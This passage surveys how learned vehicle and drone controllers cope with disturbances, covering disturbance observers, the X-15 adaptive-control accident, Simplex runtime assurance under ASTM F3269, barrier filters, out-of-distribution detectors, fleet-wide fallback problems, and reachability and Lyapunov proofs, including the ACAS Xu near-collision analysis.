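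Most of the benefit under steering errors comes from the observer rather than from learning, since a conventional controller with the same observer kept to its path about as well, though less smoothly. Learning made a difference when the actuators were delayed. The conventional controller with an observer then deteriorated sharply, as the lane-keeping example would suggest, while DIVA stayed stable despite never having trained with such a delay. On an unmodified car, the observer made no measurable difference, with an average driving score on 52 difficult routes of 69.3 with it and 70.0 without.

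Friction is DIVA's weak point, which Wang and colleagues report as a negative result. The observer does not estimate grip, which can be inferred from speed and rate of turn only near the tyres' limit. The simulated car also has unusually high grip. In the fitted model, the tyres can produce a sideways force of 2.4 to 2.65 times the load on them, compared with roughly 0.8 to 1 for a real car on dry asphalt. Training reduced this to as little as 40% of the fitted value, so the most slippery road in training was about as good as a real dry one, and the results do not show how DIVA would perform on ice.

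### Changing the path

If a path runs close to an obstacle and the wind blows towards it harder than the drone can push back, a better estimate will not prevent a collision. Choi, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, work out where this begins. In their simplest example the drone can move at a speed of 2 in any direction and the wind carries it along. They require the drone to approach an obstacle no faster than twice its remaining distance. The margin for meeting that condition is

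2 − (wind speed towards the obstacle) + 2 × (distance to the obstacle).

In winds up to 2, the margin is not negative at any safe position, so a suitable tracking controller can cope. In a wind of 2.75, the margin is negative within 0.375 of the obstacle, whatever the controller. Even farther out, a drone at full power drifts towards the obstacle at 0.75, so its path must take it out of the way before it gets there.

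BRACE therefore uses the wind estimate to change the drone's path. Two filters, one suited to slow changes and one to abrupt changes, estimate the wind from prediction errors. Twice a second, a learned planner chooses a velocity based on the drone's position, the goal, the nearest obstacle and the wind estimate. A conventional controller tracks that velocity, updating 40 times a second.

In simulation, the wind pushed a Crazyflie drone with a force of 10–50% of its weight and changed direction between four zones. With BRACE, the drone reached its goal without a collision in 59.4% of 2,500 flights, compared with 45.1% for a similar planner that received no wind estimate. A predictive controller that had the estimate but followed a fixed path did worse than both. The drone may tilt by at most 25 degrees, which limits its sideways thrust at constant height to about 47% of its weight, so failures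 are to be expected in the strongest winds. On a map with two zones, BRACE succeeded in 65.6% of flights in the same range of winds, and in nearly all of them when the wind force stayed between 20% and 40% of the drone's weight.

Choi and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie between fans, with virtual obstacles. When the fans blew from opposite sides, it succeeded in 16 of 20 flights with the estimate and 11 of 20 without, a difference that chance could explain. When they blew from the same side, it succeeded in 13 flights with the estimate and 5 without, which is harder to attribute to chance. BRACE does not guarantee safety in advance. Choi and colleagues instead use the simulated flights to calculate, with 95% confidence, a lower limit on the success rate (57.8% on the four-zone map), which applies only to winds drawn from the same distribution.

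### The X-15 accident

Neural-Fly is a form of adaptive control, a much older family of methods in which a controller changes its own coefficients during operation. The X-15, an American rocket plane that first flew in 1959, was an early test of the idea. It climbed from dense air to almost none, and a correction that was right at one altitude was far too weak or too strong at another. Pilots of two of the three aircraft selected the control gains by hand. The third had the MH-96, which adjusted them automatically. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 raised the gains until the loop began to oscillate slightly and then reduced them, so it operated close to instability by design.

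On 15 November 1967 that aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The trouble started with a wingtip experiment, whose commercial motor contained a high-voltage part that arced in thin air and disturbed the aircraft's electrical systems (NASA, 2015). Engineers had assumed the experiment was safe at all altitudes because it had flown at lower ones without incident.

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed. The arcing began one minute after launch and lasted almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin near the top of its flight. It came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of constant size, and drove the control surfaces from stop to stop at their maximum rate of 26 degrees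 per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from this oscillation. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and a design that let a failure inside it interfere with the pilot's control, only as contributing factors. The causes they name are management's failure to require environmental tests of the experiment, and the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn Adams that his controls and instruments might be unreliable. They conclude that the flight could very probably have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble, and that the limit cycle would probably not have happened if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. So the adaptive system did not start the accident, but it removed the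 last chance of recovery. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues wrote in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014) that this was the only flight accident up to then to kill a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The rate limit helps explain the oscillation. At 26 degrees per second, a control surface can swing at most 6.5 degrees either way once a second. If the controller demands a larger or faster swing, the surface lags behind, and in a high-gain loop that lag can sustain the oscillation. NASA's analysts studied this with describing functions, a classical method that replaces a nonlinear part, such as a rate limit, with its approximate response to a sine wave of a given size. One of them, Jeb Orr, warned that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed this case.

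### Rohrs's examples and the remedies

By about 1980 theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that the plant had the same structure as the model. In 1985 Charles Rohrs and three colleagues published simulated examples that showed how much stability depended on this assumption. The controller's model had a single lag of one second, but the simulated plant also had a second, much faster and well-damped response. Under ordinary feedback this omission hardly mattered, since the loop remained stable up to a gain of about 17.

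The adaptive law changed the gain in proportion to the tracking error multiplied by the plant's output. A persistent oscillation at about 2.6 cycles per second, from the command or from an outside disturbance, appeared in both the error and the output. A sine wave multiplied by itself has a positive average, so the gain crept upwards for as long as the oscillation lasted. The controller could work well for some time before the gain passed its limit and the loop became unstable. The proofs were correct, but they assumed a plant without extra dynamics, and every real vehicle has some.

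Engineers responded by restraining the adaptation. A dead zone stops it when the error is small enough to be noise, so small errors go uncorrected. Leakage continually pulls the coefficients back towards trusted values, which leaves some error even under a constant disturbance. Projection keeps the coefficients inside fixed limits, but somebody has to choose those limits, which brings back the problem of choosing a disturbance set. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek et al., 2010) reproduces the conditions of the X-15 accident in simulation and presents a replacement controller that has a stability proof and allows for actuators reaching their limits.

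NASA used adaptive control cautiously on the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket. A fixed controller steers the rocket, and the adaptive part only scales that controller's gain. It raises the gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when oscillations appear at unwanted frequencies. The same rule failed to save the X-15, but here it supplements a controller that engineers can check by classical methods. In 2013 NASA flew the software on an F/A-18 fighter through more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. On some flights engineers deliberately destabilised the airframe's bending, and the adaptive part suppressed the resulting oscillation.

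A pilot adds another feedback loop that the controller's model may leave out. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* reports that NASA flights of adaptive controllers, built to cope with damaged aircraft, revealed a potential for pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. The paper describes a remedy that reduces the aircraft's response to the stick when such an oscillation threatens, and changes the force on the stick so that the pilot can feel the reduction.

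## Safety filters, detection of unfamiliar conditions and fallback

Runtime assurance limits what a learned controller can do to the vehicle, whereas training and disturbance observers are meant to help the controller itself handle disturbances. It doesn't require proof that the controller is safe. A simpler program, which engineers can check thoroughly, monitors the vehicle during operation and overrides the learned controller when danger is near.

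### Controller, monitor and backup

The best-known arrangement is Simplex. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and its use in aerospace to Lui Sha, who in 2001 described the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), lists three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a simple safe controller as backup, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. The backup can be far less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental, because a car's backup may only need to brake.

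In the lane example, suppose the learned controller corrects half the offset and the backup corrects all of it, up to the steering's limit of 1 metre per step. The monitor switches to the backup when the offset exceeds 1 metre and switches back when it falls below 0.5 metres. The lane edge is at 1.5 metres.

| Push per step | Offset after each step (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m, constant | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 | learned controller stays in charge |
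| 0.8 m, two steps only | 0.8, 1.2, 0.2 | backup takes over, then hands back |
| 0.8 m, constant | 0.8, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 | backup takes over and keeps control |
| 1.2 m, constant | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | backup takes over, but the car leaves its lane |

Under the constant push of 0.8, the learned controller alone would have left the lane. The gap between the two thresholds prevents chattering, in which the controllers keep switching and one undoes the other's correction. If the monitor returned control as soon as the offset was back to 1 metre, the learned controller would steer on every third step and undo the backup's correction each time.

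A monitor that measures only the offset would have to be much stricter if the learned controller could issue any command. From 10 centimetres left of centre, full steering to the left and a push of 0.5 metres would put the car 1.6 metres off centre in one step, so the monitor would have to keep the learned controller switched off almost all the time. A monitor that checks each command before the steering carries it out can block the bad commands and let the rest through.

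A safety filter has to finish its check within one control period. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that formulas worked out in advance, which look one period ahead, need little computing but may be too cautious. Other designs verify the proposed commands during operation, and one of them switches to a stored safe sequence if the calculation takes too long.

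Nesti and colleagues also protect the monitor from the system that runs the neural network. The two share a chip, but software isolates them by giving each its own memory and processor time, and the monitor can take over if the network's output arrives late. The team tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

### The aviation standard F3269

ASTM, an American standards organisation, published a standard on runtime assurance for drones in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual practice of establishing before flight that every component works as intended.

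The standard adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor or backup may use them. It tests whether each value is in range and whether the values are consistent with each other under known models of motion. The standard also separates the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the backup takes over. In the lane example, the bounds are at 1.5 metres and the threshold is at 1 metre. The four rows of the table correspond to the standard's four scenarios, the last of which counts as a failure of the whole system.

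Designers have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and backup also need the level of assurance that the learned function would have needed by itself. With runtime assurance, designers therefore have to verify these smaller programs instead of the learned function, but to the same standard.

One of the standard's examples is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16 fighters. The pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious, is treated as the unproven controller. The system does not intervene until impact is imminent. An autopilot then flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. This problem suits runtime assurance unusually well because the designers knew exactly which danger the system had to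 detect.

F3269 defines coverage as the operating conditions in which both a monitor and a backup work:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Each R is the set of conditions in which one backup can keep the aircraft safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. If a drone's monitor works in winds of up to 20 metres per second and its only backup works in winds of up to 12, coverage ends at 12. The standard requires designers to keep the aircraft within coverage and gives no bound on its behaviour outside coverage.

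Engineers calculate these sets at design time, so an unmodelled disturbance can invalidate them without any obvious sign. Ice on a drone's propellers, for example, might reduce thrust below what the calculation assumed while wind speed and position stay within the ranges it covered.

### Robust invariant sets

To choose the threshold, engineers need to know which states the backup controller can still recover from. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues use the region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup controller returns the pendulum to balance. That definition doesn't account for disturbances, so a gust could still push the pendulum out of the region.

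A robust invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves while the disturbance stays within its assumed set. The 8-centimetre band that held the lane-keeping car in light winds is an example. Suppose instead that the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, and that each step halves its offset and then adds a push of at most 0.5 metres. Its next offset is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 metre, and the same bound applies at every later step, so the car never goes beyond 1 metre.

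If the push is 0.8 instead and the car is at the edge of that set, its offset becomes 1.30, 1.45 and 1.53 metres over the next three steps, approaching 1.6 as before. The offset of 1.30 is the first visible sign that the assumption has failed, and the car crosses the line two steps later.

The set depends on the policy, and the largest set that any policy can achieve is the maximal robust invariant set. For this car, it is the whole lane if the push is at most 1 metre per step. For a larger push, the set is empty because the push exceeds what the controller can correct in one step.

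For plants with momentum, the safe set shrinks more gradually. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an object that must stay within 2 units of the centre. The controller can accelerate it by up to 1 and the disturbance by up to 0.5. In the worst case, only 0.5 is left for braking, so stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 0.5) = v². An object at position x and moving outwards is safe only if x + v² ≤ 2. Without the disturbance, the condition is x + v²/2 ≤ 2. The disturbance therefore lowers the highest safe speed at the centre from 2 to about 1.4. An object passing the centre at 1.7 is still within the limit, but no controller can keep it there under the worst disturbance.

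For plants with many variables, where exact Hamilton–Jacobi calculations are impractical, Li and colleagues train a neural network to approximate such sets. Let h(x) be the margin to the nearest limit, negative once the plant has crossed it. The network estimates V(x), the smallest margin that will ever occur from state x if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. It satisfies

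V(x) = min{h(x), max over u, min over w, of V(x′)},

where x′ is the next state. The maximal robust invariant set consists of the states where V is zero or more. The method trains an adversary to find bad disturbances, and a second policy that seeks reward while choosing only commands that keep the estimated margin from going negative.

The learned set closely matched the exact one for the object with momentum. The researchers also simulated a cart balancing a pole and a drone flying in a vertical plane. Under the learned adversary's disturbances, their finished policies never broke the limits, while two earlier safe-learning methods broke them substantially. Without disturbances, all three earned similar rewards.

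This is good evidence that the method works inside its disturbance set, but it isn't a proof. The convergence theorem covers a finite set of states, not neural networks, and the adversary may not have found the worst disturbance. The disturbance also acted through the same channels as the controls, at no more than half their strength, so the controller always had enough authority to cancel it. A sideways wind on a real drone is harder to cancel because the drone has to tilt before it can push back. Li and colleagues note that the policies often broke the limits during training, so training has to take place in a simulator.

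### Barrier conditions

A safety filter alters the learned controller's command as little as necessary, where Simplex replaces the controller entirely. Many filters use a control-barrier condition. With h again the margin to a limit, one version requires

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − α) · h(x(k)) for every allowed disturbance,

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. The vehicle may use up at most a fraction α of its remaining margin at each step, even under the worst push.

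For the left lane edge, h = 1.5 − x, with offsets and corrections to the left counted as positive. If the push is at most W, the condition becomes

u ≤ α(1.5 − x) − W,

and a mirror-image condition protects the right edge. The last term is the disturbance margin. With α and W both 0.5, a car 1.2 metres left of centre has to steer at least 35 centimetres to the right. Without the margin, the filter would let it steer a further 15 centimetres to the left, and a push of 0.5 would then put it 1.85 metres off centre.

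In the earlier example, the faulty policy u = −0.5x + 0.2x³ let the car leave its lane at the tenth step under a constant push of 0.4. With the filter, which starts to intervene at about 1.08 metres, the car settles at 1.3 metres, inside the lane. Under a push of 0.8, which is outside the assumed range, the filtered car moves towards 2.1 metres, outside the lane. At the lane edge, the filter requires only 50 centimetres of correction, although the steering could provide a metre.

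Designing for a larger push can fail too. With W at 0.8 and α still 0.5, a car at the exact centre would have to steer at least 5 centimetres right to protect the left edge and at least 5 centimetres left to protect the right one, and no command can do both. Setting α to 1 removes the conflict, but the filter then lets the car use up its whole margin in one step.

### A checked layer beside an end-to-end driver

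The lane filter needs an accurate offset, but detecting what is on the road is a harder problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception. It runs a conventional obstacle detector beside TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. The detector uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. This checked layer overrides the model if the model misses an obstacle that matters.

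Geometry guarantees that this detector finds any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Taller obstacles are therefore detectable from farther away, and the detection distance sets the maximum speed from which the car can stop in time. Suppose the car detects an obstacle 40 metres away and starts braking half a second later, on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8. The maximum speed is then 77 km/h. If the friction coefficient is really 0.3, a car travelling at that speed still detects the obstacle at 40 metres but hits it at about 61 km/h. The detection guarantee still holds, but the calculated maximum speed prevents a collision only if the road has at least the assumed friction.

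Perception Simplex, the team's earlier version, could override the controller only with a full stop, and an obstacle anywhere in view could trigger it. The new version uses the driving model's lane estimates to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in the next lane and ignore the rest. It can also request a new plan that accounts for the detected obstacle, and brake only if that plan fails the check too. TransFuser++ cannot accept such requests, so the researchers tested replanning with another planner in a separate simulator.

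Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer to rely on unverified output. The new version of Perception Simplex relies on unverified lane estimates, and Bansal and colleagues prove that it keeps its guarantee against missed obstacles as long as those estimates are correct. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the new version is riskier than the original. If each fault then has a 50% chance of passing to the next stage, the car acts wrongly 62.5% of the time with the new version, compared with 50% with the original and 75% with the learned model alone.

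Lane and obstacle detection use the same camera and lidar data, so spray could degrade both at once, but the proof treats them as independent because neither uses the other's output. The researchers also assume working sensors and stationary obstacles, and they ran their main tests in simulated daylight and clear weather with no traffic. Their design protects against errors in the learned model, but not against most of the disturbances that might cause them.

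### How detectors of unfamiliar input work

Another kind of monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, covers dozens of such detectors. Most compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

Distance-based detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is a common measure that accounts for quantities that normally vary together. Suppose steering angle and rate of turn have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations to the left of their averages, as in an ordinary bend, the distance is 2.1. If the steering is two to the left and the rate of turn is two to the right, the distance is 8.9, which suggests a skid even though neither value is unusual by itself.

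Density-based detectors estimate how common each kind of input was in training. They can find a gap in the middle of the data, which measuring distance from the average would miss.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. The networks tend to give similar outputs on familiar inputs, where the training data constrained them all, and different outputs elsewhere. According to the York review, current ensembles are insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, although they can help with checks before operation.

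The remaining large group of detectors uses reconstruction or prediction errors. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. Other detectors predict the vehicle's next state and compare it with the measured one. They can respond to a change in tyre friction even when every camera image looks normal. A disturbance observer also uses this prediction error, but it cancels the disturbance, whereas a detector raises an alarm.

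Error rates for these detectors have mostly been measured on collections of still images. ODIN, a detector in the review, slightly alters each image and rescales the network's confidence before applying a threshold. Its developers reported in 2018 that, on one standard test with small photographs, it missed 4.3% of unfamiliar images while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones. The unmodified confidence score missed 34.7% at the same false-alarm rate. In a car that processes ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce one false alarm every two seconds on average.

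Good results on one test may not carry over to another. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison in which no method was best across all datasets and networks. They also cite a detector with over 90% accuracy on images close to the familiar kinds. But its users had given it the names of the unfamiliar classes beforehand, which nobody can do for an unmodelled disturbance.

Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. Suppose the lane-keeping car normally meets random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and its monitor flags any estimated push above 0.3 metres. A constant push of 0.4 metres is then added to the random ones. The table assumes ten steps per second and that the random pushes are independent and normally distributed.

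| Flags needed in a row | Time between false alarms | Chance of missing the push at first | Typical offset at earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 seconds | 16% | 0.4 m |
| 2 | 3.8 hours | 29% | 0.6 m |
| 3 | 59 days | 40% | 0.7 m |

Even the strictest rule would produce a false alarm about every 85 minutes somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 cars driving continuously. Real errors cluster, for instance on a rough stretch of road, so false alarms would be more frequent than the table indicates.

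### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would not reliably detect danger. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings are unfamiliar and may make its network very uncertain, but they don't affect the risk of collision. A car that stopped for every harmless unfamiliar input would be useless, and its operators would soon learn to distrust the alarm.

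Familiar input can also be dangerous. A detector that examines camera images will not flag black ice, for instance, because the road looks normal. A network may also have learned a common situation badly. The review criticises studies that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, and argues that detectors should concentrate on features that matter for the task. For a car, a 10% increase in braking distance matters more than an unusual sky.

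The alarm also has to come early enough. Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h towards a flat, icy bend with a radius of 200 metres. If the friction coefficient on the ice is 0.1, the car can take the bend at up to 50 km/h. A detector that senses the ice from a distance lets the car brake on the dry road before it, where the friction coefficient is 0.8. Slowing to 50 km/h there takes about 40 metres, including the distance covered during a half-second reaction time. A detector based on prediction errors cannot respond until the tyres are on the ice, where slowing by the same amount takes about 230 metres with the same reaction time. If the ice begins just before the bend, this detector's alarm is correct but comes too late for the car to slow down enough.

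The time a detector takes to run adds to the delay. The York review found that very few papers report this time, and even fewer report the worst case, which a designer following F3269 would need.

### When a safe stop is unavailable

After an alarm, an automated car usually seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable state that in most cases means a stop. This is meant to be less risky than continuing, but it can still be unsafe, for example if the car stops on a level crossing, in rising floodwater or across the exit of a fire station. A drone has to keep flying until it finds somewhere to land, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air.

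On a motorway, stopping can be worse than driving on slowly. Suppose fog limits visibility to 50 metres, and a human driver approaching from behind at 108 km/h needs a second to react. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the driver hits a stationary car at about 87 km/h. If the car ahead is still moving at 36 km/h, the driver slows to its speed with about 4 metres to spare. The better fallback is then to continue slowly to an exit, provided that the car's perception still works well enough for steering. Pulling over onto a hard shoulder also needs perception, whose failure may have caused the alarm.

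F3269 allows several backups and a rule for choosing among them, such as picking the one with the least risky outcome. A car might slow down, leave the motorway or stop in its lane, depending on what still works. Each option requires its own evidence, and applying the rule requires reliable information about the surroundings.

Remote staff can help when a car's software can't handle a situation, but their number is limited. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request occupies one person for a minute. About eight people are then busy on average, so a team of 15 seems ample. If traffic signals fail across the city, as in the San Francisco outage of December 2025, each car might reach a junction without working signals after every five minutes of driving and request permission to cross. The team can answer 15 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about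 once every 67 minutes and spends roughly an hour waiting for it. At any moment, about 925 of the 1,000 cars are stationary, many of them at junctions.

Treating the cars' requests as independent is a planning error, because all the cars run the same software and respond to a shared disturbance in the same way. If each car independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of having to stop, about one car in the fleet would stop per hour, and the chance of ten or more stopping in the same hour would be about one in nine million. Those odds do not apply when a disturbance is shared. A detector's false alarms can also be shared, for example when low sun strikes every car on the same side of the city.

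A fallback that is safe for one car may block roads and delay ambulances when a thousand cars use it at once. Developers can look for this problem by simulating the whole fleet during a traffic signal outage, with the actual number of remote staff. Tests of one car at a time would not reveal it.

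## Proving limits on behaviour under bounded disturbances

A proof can cover every sequence of disturbances within a stated set, whereas simulations cover only those that someone chooses to run. For the lane-keeping car, such a proof takes a few lines because the policy is one short formula. For a neural network, a computer must first calculate limits on the network's output.

### Following a set of states

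Closed-loop reachability follows a whole set of states through the control loop. Let X(k) be the set of states the vehicle might be in at step k, and W the disturbance set. The next set contains every state that any allowed disturbance can produce from any of them:

X(k+1) = {f(x, π(x), w) for every x in X(k) and every w in W}.

The computer repeats this calculation for a fixed number of steps and checks whether any of the sets contains an unsafe state. If none does, no allowed disturbance can bring the vehicle to an unsafe state within those steps.

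Suppose the lane-keeping car starts within 0.2 metres of the centre, corrects half of its offset at each step and meets pushes of at most 0.5 metres. After one step it is at most 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 metres off centre, and after two steps at most 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres. The lane edge is at 1.5 metres, so the car stays in its lane.

This calculation uses the fact that x + u equals 0.5x. Plain interval arithmetic ignores this relation because it computes a range for each quantity separately and then adds the ranges. The offset lies within 0.2 metres, the correction within 0.1 and the push within 0.5, so the bound after one step is 0.8 metres. After the second step it is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.7 metres, which is beyond the lane edge. This is a false alarm, because the bound includes a case where the car is 0.8 metres to the left and steers 0.4 metres further left, which the policy never does.

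Computing the exact sets of reachable states is intractable for nonlinear systems with neural controllers, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025). Tools instead compute what the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls sound over-approximations, which are larger sets that are certain to contain the exact ones. If the larger sets contain no unsafe states, neither do the exact sets. If they do, the alarm may be false, so the result is "unknown" until a simulation finds a real failure or a tighter calculation rules one out.

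Splitting the set into pieces gives a tighter bound. The table gives the largest possible offset in metres, and the last column is for pieces at most 10 centimetres wide.

| Step | Exact | Intervals | Intervals on pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3.05 | 0.99 |

The pieces require 4 calculations in the first step and 13 in the second. Each additional state variable multiplies the count, as it does for the grids in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

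Preserving the link between the offset x and the command u is usually better. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the input z lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and the straight line (z + 1)/2. A tool can chain such lines through all the layers to enclose the network's command between two straight-line functions of the offset. If it finds that a lane-keeping network's command always lies within 5 centimetres of −0.5x, the first two bounds are 0.65 and 0.88 metres, without any cutting. Where the lines are too loose, the tool can treat positive and negative z separately, which makes each case exact, but 30 such neurons can produce a billion combinations.

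The network's 5-centimetre error has the same effect as a slightly stronger push. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this equivalence to transfer guarantees from a conventional controller to a network that imitates it, provided the conventional controller can tolerate a disturbance as large as the network's worst imitation error. In the lane example, a proof that the conventional controller keeps the car within 1.1 metres of the centre under pushes of up to 0.55 metres also covers a network that errs by at most 0.05 metres under pushes of up to 0.5 metres.

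Vehicles keep moving between commands, so *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network's command and following the equations of motion for as long as the vehicle holds that command. Each round starts from the previous round's overestimate of the vehicle's possible states, so the excess can build up over a long journey.

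### Lyapunov certificates

A Lyapunov certificate covers all future time, while reachability analysis usually covers a limited number of steps. The certificate is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the vehicle moves under its controller. If V is pictured as height in a bowl, the vehicle always moves downhill, so it cannot climb over the rim and must approach the bottom.

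A disturbance weakens this guarantee. In a continuous-time version of the lane example, the offset x changes at the rate −0.5x + w, where w is the disturbance. With V = x², the rate of change of V is −x² + 2xw. Without a disturbance, this is negative everywhere except at the centre, so the car returns there. If the disturbance can reach W in either direction, the worst case is −x² + 2|x|W, which is negative only where |x| is greater than 2W. With W at 0.5, the certificate guarantees that the car moves back towards a band 1 metre either side of the centre, but not that it gets any closer.

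Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train one network as the controller and another as V. They assume a known limit ε(x) on the disturbance, which may vary with the state, and require

(∂V/∂x) · f(x, π(x)) + ‖(∂V/∂x) · G‖ · ε(x) < 0 wherever ‖x‖ ≥ μ,

where f is the rate of change without a disturbance and G gives the directions in which the disturbance acts. The second term is the most that the disturbance can raise V. Within a distance μ of the target, V may rise. Without disturbances μ can be zero, and the vehicle converges to the target.

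With disturbances, the vehicle can end up farther from the origin than μ, the radius of the region where the certificate fails. Suppose the state has two parts, p and q, and V = p² + 4q². The smallest level curve of V that encloses the circle of radius μ extends to 2μ along p, so the vehicle can drift that far.

Training can enforce the condition only at sample states. Proving it between them requires a limit on how fast the left-hand side can change. If the condition holds at one state with a margin of 0.1, and the value changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the condition also holds within 0.02 of that state. In one dimension, 50 such checks cover a range of length 2, but the number again multiplies with each added dimension. Wei and colleagues use networks with a built-in limit on their rate of change and also bound their second and third derivatives, so that each check covers a larger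 region. They validated the method in simulation on six systems, including a unicycle that follows a path and a drone flying in a vertical plane.

Their method requires the equations of motion. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) start from measurements instead in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*. They assume that the equations combine known functions, such as the sine of a pendulum's angle, with unknown coefficients. Disturbances during the recording leave the coefficients uncertain, so V has to decrease for every set of coefficients that fits the data to within a stated error. In their example, 50 samples of an inverted pendulum, each with an error of up to 0.01, were enough to certify a network that balances it. More data made the proof harder because their overall error bound grows with the square root of the number of samples, but they report success with up to 1,000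 samples.

However, this robustness covers only disturbances in the recorded data. The three researchers certify an equation that includes no disturbances during operation, so their theorem does not cover a gust that hits the pendulum while the finished controller is running. The proof is also incomplete near the upright position, where it needs an upper limit on how sharply the pendulum's controlled motion can curve. The researchers estimate this limit by sampling many points rather than proving it. Their check there passes by a factor of about four, so a small underestimate would not matter.

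### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or to do nothing. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers later proposed replacing the table with 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, which take up a thousandth of the space.

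Most proofs about these networks concern a single decision, for example that the network commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such proofs do not establish that the two aircraft avoid each other, because that also depends on how the controlled aircraft turns and what the networks advise next. They analysed the closed loop of an early prototype with almost no disturbances: sensors were perfect, the controlled aircraft followed advice immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed and the intruder flew straight.

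Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. This is quick in the lane example. With pushes of at most 0.5 metres, the car can reach an offset of 1.5 metres only from an offset of at least 2 metres, so no path leads out of the lane from inside it. For the aircraft, a near-collision meant coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all near-collisions into about 1.3 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. They then traced each group back second by second until no earlier states remained or the path reached a starting point with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. They also rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so the computer only had to run each network on a finite list of inputs.

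The search found near-collisions in less than a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which the two researchers consider a likely cause.

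They then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved in 32 minutes that the system with rounded inputs is safe in that range. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof would apply to few unmanned aircraft. At 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision.

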